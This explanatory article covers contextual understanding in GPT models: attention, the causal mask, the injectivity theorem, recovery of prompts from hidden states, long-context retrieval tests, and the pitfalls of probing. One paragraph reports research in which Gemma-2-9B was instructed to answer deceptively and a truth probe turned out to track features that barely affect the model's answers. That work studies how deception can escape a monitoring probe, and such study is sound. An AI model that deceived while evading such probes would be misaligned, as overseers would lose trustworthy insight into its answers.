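# Contextual understanding in GPT models: whether a model's internal representation of a text amounts to comprehension

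## How a GPT model takes in a text

A GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. OpenAI coined the name for its own models, the ones behind ChatGPT. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies the label "GPT-like" to all decoder-only transformers, which include Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. These systems can work out what a pronoun refers to and answer questions about a document that did not exist when they were trained, an ability usually called contextual understanding. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside the network deserves the word "understanding", and much of their disagreement is about what happens between the text going in and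 the next word coming out.

### Tokens and prediction

Given a text, a language model assigns each item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the words "So long and thanks for". To write, a program picks an item according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In training, the model predicts the next item throughout trillions of words of text. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) to make the item that actually came next more probable, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts about the world.

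One very short story will do to follow the process through:

> The peach is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The right continuation is "watch". The story is a simplified version of a test in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used seven boxes with up to three objects in each. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier use of the test, in which the descriptions of the boxes came with one to twelve changes to their contents. When none of the changes affects the box in question, a model can succeed by copying from the opening description. Here copying gives the wrong answer, "peach".

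The items in the vocabulary are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. If each word, numeral and full stop in the box story is one token, the story has 25 tokens, each in a numbered position.

### Embeddings, layers and the residual stream

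The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, which it looks up in a fixed table with one row per vocabulary item. This row, the token's embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, so the two occurrences of "peach" start with identical embeddings. Because the embedding doesn't depend on position, word order has to be added separately. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), adds to each embedding a second vector whose entries are sines and cosines of the token's position. Many later designs put information about relative position into every layer instead.

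From there on, each position has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the term and describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. Every layer takes its input from the running vector and adds its result back in. Each addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A hidden state is the value of the vector at one position after one layer.

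A layer does two things in turn. Attention copies in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range, the update for the vector $x$ at one position is

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FFN}(x).$$

The feed-forward part (FFN) consists mainly of two tables of weights. In one common interpretation, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, the first table acts as a set of pattern detectors, and each detector that responds adds its own vector from the second table. The FFN has no access to other positions, so any information about a peach in the vector at "contains" must come through attention.

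*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 36 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers for gpt-oss-120b, and 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives its total as 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. Multiplying positions by layers by vector length gives about 2.6 million numbers for the 25 tokens of the box story in gpt-oss-120b, and about 16 million in the Llama model.

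### Attention, worked by hand

For each position, the model multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the position under update goes up against the keys of the available positions. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the model copies in. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

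$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack up the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The match between a query and a key is their dot product: multiply the entries pair by pair and add up the results. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores push softmax into a region where training hardly changes anything.

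Suppose the model is updating the vector at "1" in the first sentence, "The peach is in Box 1". To keep the arithmetic short, this example has only three available tokens, "peach", "in" and "1" itself, and every vector has two entries. The numbers are invented. The query at "1" is (2, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peach | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
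| in | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (0, 1) |

The weights come from $e^{2.83}$, $e^{0.71}$ and $e^{1.41}$, which are about 16.92, 2.03 and 4.11 and add up to 23.06; 16.92 divided by 23.06 is 0.73. The output is the weighted sum of the values,

$$0.73\,(4,0)+0.09\,(1,0)+0.18\,(0,1)\approx(3.0,\ 0.2).$$

If the running vector at "1" was (1, 1) beforehand, it is now (4.0, 1.2), and most of the change came from "peach".

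Suppose the sentence is instead "The watch is in Box 1", and "watch" has the same key as "peach", since both name a thing that can be in a box, but a different value, (0, 4). The weights stay the same, the output becomes (0.1, 3.1), and the vector at "1" ends up as (1.1, 4.1). The numeral's embedding hasn't changed, but its final vector is different because an earlier word is different.

A real layer runs many such operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers, and another matrix combined their outputs into one full-length vector. Tang and colleagues found heads similar to the made-up one in the example in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained heavily on program code. These early-layer heads operate at a box's number, attend to the phrase about its contents and help link the objects to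 the box.

Ordinary words shift in the same way. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank". The model has already processed "pond" and "trees" when it reaches "bank", so the vector there can move towards the waterside sense and away from the financial one. Another of their examples shows the limits of this. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if "wide" replaces "tired", "it" means the road. Because the deciding word comes after "it", a GPT model has the same vectors at "it" in both sentences, perhaps with traces of both chicken and road, and can distinguish the two readings only at a later position.

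### The causal mask and the key-value cache

A GPT model uses a causal mask to keep each position in the text from attending to later ones. The mask sets the attention scores of those later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Without it, the model could copy the next token from the input during training instead of learning to predict it.

Because of the mask, the hidden states at the first "peach" in the box story depend only on "The peach". They do not change when the third sentence takes the peach out of the box. The model can only produce new vectors at later positions, so the effect of "Remove" has to come from how the model combines the old vectors with the new ones.

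Earlier vectors never change, so the program computes them only once. It stores the keys and values of every position at every layer in memory, in the key-value cache. If the model continues the story with "watch", the program runs only the new token through the layers, comparing the token's queries with the keys already in the cache.

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the final "the". It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each vocabulary item, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the vector in the early layers as little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the next token can be read from it directly.

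### What "a representation of the input" can mean

Discussions of whether GPT models understand text often refer to the model's representation of its input, but this phrase is ambiguous. In its widest sense, it means all the stored vectors, at every position and layer, a collection that grows with the text. These vectors are a very full record of the text, but that is weak evidence of comprehension, because a photocopy is also a full record.

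Other writers mean the single vector at the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes this as the only position with access to the entire input, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes it as the only state from which the model can produce the next token. The vector has a fixed length, which is 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b, whether the text has 25 tokens or 25,000. It doesn't have to contain the whole input, because attention can retrieve information from the cache at each layer. It has to carry only what bears on the next token, although according to a mathematical proof, two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same vector there.

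The most demanding sense is a compact model of the situation the text describes. For the box story, that would be some internal equivalent of "Box 1 holds a watch and nothing else". Psychologists call the human reader's version a situation model. It leaves out the wording, so the three-sentence story and the single sentence "The watch is in Box 1" would lead to the same final state. If the story had several boxes, a situation model would also include the contents of those nobody has asked about yet.

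Tang and colleagues tested whether the last vector contains a situation model of this kind. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given fact from hidden states, on CodeLlama-13B's vector at the final "the". Some probes predicted which of the seven boxes an object was in, if any. For objects mentioned in the text, they were right less than 30 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. Other probes predicted only whether an object was in the box that the last sentence asks about, and these were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The vector held the answer to the question but little about the other six boxes. These probes are linear, so they would miss information encoded nonlinearly, and other positions might hold a fuller account. Still, if the last vector held an orderly inventory of all the boxes, the first set of probes should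 have done much better. The researchers think the model gathers the relevant information when the question arrives rather than keeping a running account.

### The dispute

If a model answers "watch", it may have represented a box whose contents changed twice. It may equally have picked the one object in the text that does not come after the word "Remove", which works on this story and requires no idea of what a box is. The disagreement over comprehension in GPT models is about whether their answers generally come from grasping what the text says or from matching patterns in its wording. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the sceptical view that models rely on surface statistics, in effect counting which words follow which on an enormous scale. They compare this view of models to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine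 that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a giant table. They argue that training a network to predict the next token leaves open how it does so, and that researchers have found internal structures much richer than word counts, although they accept that shallow tricks operate alongside those structures. Good answers alone cannot settle the question. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports the finding in its title for natural stories, but a sceptic can accept the scores and still ask whether those small models followed the story or only its words.

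## Whether the whole input is kept, and how much of it is used

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts practically never end in the same vector in an idealised GPT model, even though the vector has a fixed length however long the text is. People had often assumed that two texts could share a vector, because some of the steps that produce it discard information when taken alone. Softmax, for example, returns the same weights if every score goes up by the same amount.

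### The theorem and its conditions

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The function here takes a text $s$, up to some maximum length, and returns the final hidden state at the last token, $\mathbf{r}(s;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The theorem is that, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{r}(s;\theta) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta).$$

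The probability is over the parameters' random starting values before training, and the result then holds for all pairs of texts at once. It also extends to the full set of vectors at any one layer, because the model computes the last vector from that set. Two texts with identical sets would therefore also have identical last vectors.

The starting parameters must come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the prediction error) with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series can describe it around any point. Softmax and the usual functions inside the feed-forward networks meet this condition.

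The proof fixes two texts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the parameters:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert \mathbf{r}(s;\theta)-\mathbf{r}(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper that a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting. To rule out "zero everywhere", we need only one setting of the parameters at which the two vectors differ, which is easy to build by hand. If one version of the box story starts "The peach" and another starts "The watch", one attention head at the last position can attend almost entirely to the second token and copy it. The vectors then differ, so $h$ is not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn parameters avoid its zeros. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the parameters that give at least one pair identical vectors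 still form a set of measure zero.

That argument covers an untrained network. For training, Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step can stretch or bend parameter space but, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, cannot flatten a region with volume into one with none. Parameters that begin outside the thin curves therefore stay outside them.

Anyone can still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. A more practical limit is that the theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers round. One vector in the 70-billion-parameter Llama holds 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each make 131,072 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 7,700 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must share one. Nearly all of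 these possible texts are random strings of tokens, though, so the count is weak evidence about texts that people write.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 passages of web text, encyclopedia articles and program code, and compared the last vectors of every pair in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. No two vectors matched in about 5 billion comparisons. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten passages with the closest vectors, appended every vocabulary item to each, and compared the results in GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs. These are still a tiny share of all possible pairs, so the search is mainly useful for showing how far the vectors are from colliding.

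*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) shows that vectors stay distinct after rounding if it moves each by less than half the smallest distance between them. For the Llama passages, that limit would be 0.31. In Llama 3 and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits caused no collisions, and rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Von Strauss also found that for the pairs of texts that are hardest to tell apart, the distance per differing token shrinks as texts get longer.

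### Getting the prompt back

If every text has its own vectors, it should be possible to recover the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model and one layer's hidden states at every position. It relies on the causal mask, which makes the vector at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. For the box story, it would run as follows.

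1. Take the stored vector at position 1. Run the model on one vocabulary item after another and compare the resulting vector with the stored one. Only "The" matches.
2. Keep "The" and go to position 2. Run the model on "The" followed by each candidate until the vector matches, which happens at "peach".
3. Carry on in the same way, always with the recovered tokens in front, up to the last position.

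With 25 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 3.2 million trials. In practice, SIPIT uses gradients (the direction in which a small change to the input would bring the vectors closer) to decide which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when trying candidates in random order. Some of those prompts were random strings, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. On compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token.

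SIPIT recovers a text one token at a time, using a stored vector for each token, so it doesn't have to recover the whole text from a single vector. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from that vector to future work.

In a second attempt, recovery depended on how extensive the search was. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked through GPT-2 Small position by position, using ten-token prompts from web pages. They adjusted an artificial embedding by gradient steps until the model's output came close to the stored vector, and only then tested the nearest real tokens. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, they recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to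 97.5 per cent. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered 100 per cent and took 0.65 seconds per token, against about 30 seconds for their most accurate version.

The errors were mostly in the most common tokens, such as "the", "of", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings are so close together that a tiny error results in the wrong token, and one wrong token spoils the recovery of those after it. Names, digits and technical terms were recovered almost perfectly. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that anyone who stores hidden states should protect them like the text itself.

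### Why a perfect record is not comprehension

A photocopy or a sound recording can also be lossless, and the theorem strengthens the comparison because it already holds for the untrained network. A GPT model with random parameters produces gibberish, yet its last vector identifies the input as uniquely as a trained model's does, so this property does not come from training.

Comprehension also seems to require treating some different texts alike, as a situation model does with the long and short versions of the box story. Injectivity guarantees only that the vectors for the two versions differ somewhere. They could still agree in every respect that matters for the box, or in none.

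When a model gets a question about its input wrong, its vectors still contain the text, so the error is not caused by lost text. Information can be present without affecting the model's output, and this difference between keeping information and using it is easiest to see in long inputs.

### Finding facts in long inputs

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported the best-known failure to use the whole input. Language models answered less accurately when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. Around the same time, developers began using needle-in-a-haystack tests to advertise how much text their models could handle. In these tests, a model must find a fact stated in one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

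These tests are easier than they look, because if the question shares a distinctive word with the hidden sentence, attention can find the sentence by matching that word. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to remove this help. In one item of this type, the hidden sentence is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years" and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. Brandade contains fish, but neither "fish" nor "Brandade" appears near Stuart, so a model can find the right sentence only by using learned information about the dish.

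Small models do badly with long texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 per cent on the NoLiMa test with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2 per cent with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering test, its score fell from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent. The paper's method, which adjusts the encoding of positions according to the question, raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1 per cent. At least some of the failures therefore occur because the model doesn't direct attention to the right part of the text.

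Larger and newer models do much better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended the test to a million characters, somewhere above 200,000 tokens. For each hidden sentence, they asked a one-hop question that names the category ("fish-based meals") and a two-hop question that names the dish. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 when the models had to reply with the answer alone.

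| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

With 16 cases per cell, a difference of two or three could easily be chance, which is probably why Gemini 3 Flash did better on the longer text. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell too far for chance to explain. At a million characters it answered every one-hop question, so it could find Stuart's sentence, but it missed most of the two-hop questions about the same sentences. GPT-5's score barely fell. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from 2026, did much worse than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is a year older.

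### What these tests measure beyond retrieval

Finding and inferring are hard to separate in the two-hop questions. Before a model can look for a vegan, it must work out that vegans can't eat Brandade. The search depends on understanding this, or at least on an association that serves the same purpose, so a failure could come from either the search or the inference.

Writing out intermediate steps helps with both. Banerjee and colleagues asked models to reason briefly before answering, while still requiring them to cite the lines they relied on. With the haystack unchanged, accuracy on two-hop questions rose for every model tested, by an average of 12.3 percentage points. On one-hop questions the gain was 2.2 points. A model that has written "Brandade contains fish" has a new token in its context from which to search and has completed one of the two steps.

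A model can also answer from its training instead of the text. Banerjee and colleagues added a second hidden sentence that supplied the linking fact, and checked whether the models cited both sentences. GPT-5 cited each of them more than 95 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 65 per cent of the time and the linking fact only 21 per cent, perhaps because it had already learned the fact in training. The researchers then made the linking fact false, for example by stating that black coffee has milk, and told the models to answer from the text alone. Average accuracy dropped from 76.2 to 69.2 per cent. A citation doesn't prove that a model used the sentence, but a false fact changes the right answer, so a model that still answers correctly is using at least that fact from the input.

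Another of their tests used real documents. The input was eleven research papers, typically about 32,000 characters in all, and the questions came with answers from human experts. On the 38 questions that the papers could answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, with GPT-5 as the grader. The sample is too small to rank the models. The input is short by current standards, so length is unlikely to be the main reason the models fell about a third short of a perfect score. Part of the shortfall came from the models wrongly calling 13 to 16 per cent of these questions unanswerable.

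### When a model has the facts and still fails

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of a gap between storing a text and using it. They split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and question, and put thousands of irrelevant tokens between the two. The evidence was in one block at the very start, where it is easiest to find. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

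With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, as many as in their short form, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 per cent lower. In one example, the task is to find $x_3$ given $x_1=100$, $x_2=x_1$ and $x_3=x_2+46$. The model answers 146 in the short version. With 25,000 spaces inserted, it restates the equations correctly and works out that $x_2$ is 100, but three lines later it writes that it does not have the value of $x_2$.

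Long inputs are difficult partly because irrelevant tokens compete with relevant ones for attention. Suppose the key of the one relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0. Softmax then gives the relevant token 60 per cent of the weight among 100 others, but only 0.15 per cent among 100,000. Du and colleagues tested whether this competition explains their result by masking the irrelevant tokens, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question, which suggests that large distances themselves impair the models' performance.

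It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the two small open models in the study all date from 2024. Even among these, the stronger models often lost little accuracy. With 30,000 spaces inserted, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the general-knowledge problems and 7 on the mathematics, while Gemini's mathematics score rose. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge but only 6 on mathematics, which looks more like a specific fault than a general rule. Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant evidence and then receives a new, short prompt made of the recitation and the question. This raised GPT-4o's score on a standard long-input test by up to 4 per cent.

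Developers have made room for ever longer inputs. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, list a limit of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, more than the roughly 753,000 in *War and Peace*. They then tested models with much less context, usually 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. The long documents stayed in files that the model could search, and a program regularly replaced the accumulated history with a shorter version. The tests included questions that require comparing several financial reports or legal cases, where no single passage holds the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 lost little or no accuracy. For tasks like these, a complete record of the input in the model's vectors is mostly unnecessary, provided the model can look up what it needs.

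## How researchers read what a model represents

Researchers can train a probe to predict the location of the peach from a hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable. They can also change the hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes, which tests whether the model uses the information.

### Linear probes

The simplest kind of probe is linear. To build one for the box story, a researcher would run the model on many similar stories, save the hidden state $h$ at the box's number each time, and label it with the object in the box. An optimisation procedure then looks for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ such that

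$$\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

gives the correct label a high probability. The language model itself does not change. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new stories.

Each row of $A$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a label's score depends on how far the hidden state extends in that direction. In the worked example of attention, the vector at "1" ended up as (4.0, 1.2) when the box held a peach and (1.1, 4.1) when it held a watch. Suppose a probe has the row (1, 0) for "peach" and the row (0, 1) for "watch", and $b$ is zero. The peach vector gets scores of 4.0 and 1.2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.94 for "peach". The watch vector gets a probability of 0.95 for "watch".

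A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can't do much computation of its own. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, can find information that a linear probe misses, but they also have more capacity to compute the answer themselves instead of reading it from the model.

### Why a high score can mislead

A probe can score well just by guessing a common label. If nine boxes in ten are empty, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right 90 per cent of the time. Jiang (2026) encountered this problem in *Refit the Probe*, where the label was the number of open brackets in program code. Only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred, and ordinary accuracy differed by up to 55 percentage points from accuracy weighted equally across counts. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a baseline, such as always choosing the most common label, or with the same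 probe trained on a network with random parameters. Even an untrained GPT model's vectors identify the text, so a probe may do well on them although the network has learned nothing.

A label can also correlate with something trivial, such as position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether a hidden state from written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes outscored the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale from 0.5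 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

A harder problem is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all the information in the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The injectivity theorem implies that practically every GPT model has such representations.

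Their remedy is a control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Peach" might always count as a preposition. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested this on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer.

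| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The real-task scores are almost equal, but the nonlinear probe would have predicted meaningless labels nearly as well, so its score is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

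Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probing method scored 74 per cent on them, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method learned unusually little by itself. Each random label still depends on the word it is assigned to, and hidden states contain that word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

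### How much the decoder works out for itself

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, provides a striking case of a high score that comes mostly from the decoder. The study uses bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories along these lines:

> Mary went to the kitchen. Mary picked up the football. Mary went to the garden. Mary dropped the football. Mary went to the office.

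Liu ran Qwen2.5-7B on stories with four people, three objects and six rooms, and saved the hidden state from a middle layer at the end of each sentence. Liu then tried to recover the location of every object after every sentence from these states. In one example story, the football is in the garden after the third sentence, even though that sentence doesn't mention it, and it stays there when Mary leaves. A linear probe got 42.0 per cent of the locations right, but it did not get every location right in any story.

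A more elaborate decoder got 98.1 per cent right from the same hidden states. It had three advantages over the linear probe:

- **Intermediate labels.** In training, it learned to predict where each person was and who held each object. It never received the locations of the objects as labels.
- **Learned transitions.** It chose a whole sequence of states for each person or object, for example kitchen, kitchen, garden, garden, office for Mary. Each state $y_t$ in the sequence added $u_t(y_t)+A(y_{t-1},y_t)+B_t(y_{t-1},y_t)$ to the total score. Here $u_t$ measures how well the state fits the hidden state at sentence $t$, $A$ is a general tendency to stay put, and $B_t$ adjusts that tendency when the sentence reports a change.
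- **An update rule.** Liu wrote this by hand. If somebody holds the object, it is where that person is. If nobody holds it, it stays where it was.

Leaving out some of these advantages shows how much each contributes.

| Decoder | Object locations correct |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained on object locations | 42.0% |
| Nonlinear decoder with learned transitions, trained on object locations | 51.5% |
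| Intermediate labels and update rule, no transitions | 46.2% |
| The same, with one fixed set of transitions | 67.4% |
| The same, with transitions that depend on the sentence | 98.1% |

To test how much of the state Qwen held and how much the decoder computed, Liu ran a control that replaced the hidden states with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder still got 98.5 per cent right. It only needs to extract what the current sentence reports from each vector, because its own transitions and update rule do the tracking. The 98.1 per cent obtained from Qwen's hidden states is therefore no evidence that those states encoded where the football was. Hidden states from five models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all gave between 97.2 and 98.7 per cent, with no clear advantage for the larger ones, which also fits this explanation.

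Decoders that read each hidden state independently give a better idea of what the model represented. A nonlinear one was right about people's locations 50.9 per cent of the time and about who held an object 74.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing among six rooms and "unknown" would be right about locations about 14 per cent of the time, though some of the gap will come from common labels and from sentences that state where somebody went. Qwen's hidden state at the end of a sentence seems to contain some of the story's state but lack much of it. The missing information may be at other positions, or the model may work it out only when asked a question, as probes for box contents suggested CodeLlama-13B does.

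### Information the model does not use

A probe may also decode a fact that has no effect on what the model does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict numbers far ahead from the model's hidden states, but the model wouldn't be planning anything.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe detects in Gemma-2-9B with what affects the model's answers. The probe distinguishes true from false statements. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its hidden states into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then ranked the features by how closely they line up with the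 probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice of answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would produce fewer than one.

Removing the features on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Most of the features this probe weighted heavily therefore had little effect on the model's answers. Even the features on both lists did not control whether the model answered truthfully. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the model more accurate.

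A failed probe is also poor evidence that a model isn't using something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions affected the model's count, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count easily, but changing the vectors had no effect on the model's answer.

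### Changing a hidden state on purpose

The most common intervention is activation patching. With the box story, a researcher would run the model on the original text, where the answer is "watch", and on a version with "Remove the watch", where the answer is "peach". The researcher would then repeat the second run, replacing one hidden state with the one from the same position and layer in the original run. If the answer changes to "watch", that hidden state carried information that affects the answer. Repeating this at every position and layer shows where the information travels.

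Ferrando and colleagues list other replacements, including zeros, an average over many texts, and a hidden state from a noisy input. A vector of zeros may be so unlike anything the model normally produces that it changes the answer simply by disrupting the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring success could lead to very different conclusions about which parts of a model are important.

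Patching can also test what an intermediate state represents. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the answer. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A feature that merely accompanied the word "Dallas" would probably not have this effect.

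To find out whether a model needs some information, researchers often erase the direction that a probe has found. If $w$ is that direction, with length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w .$$

Researchers often erase the direction a probe reads and then test the model. If it does worse, they usually conclude that it needed the information, and if nothing changes, that it didn't. Jiang shows that both conclusions can be wrong, because the information may still be in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state records a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Erasing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the fact from the second entry.

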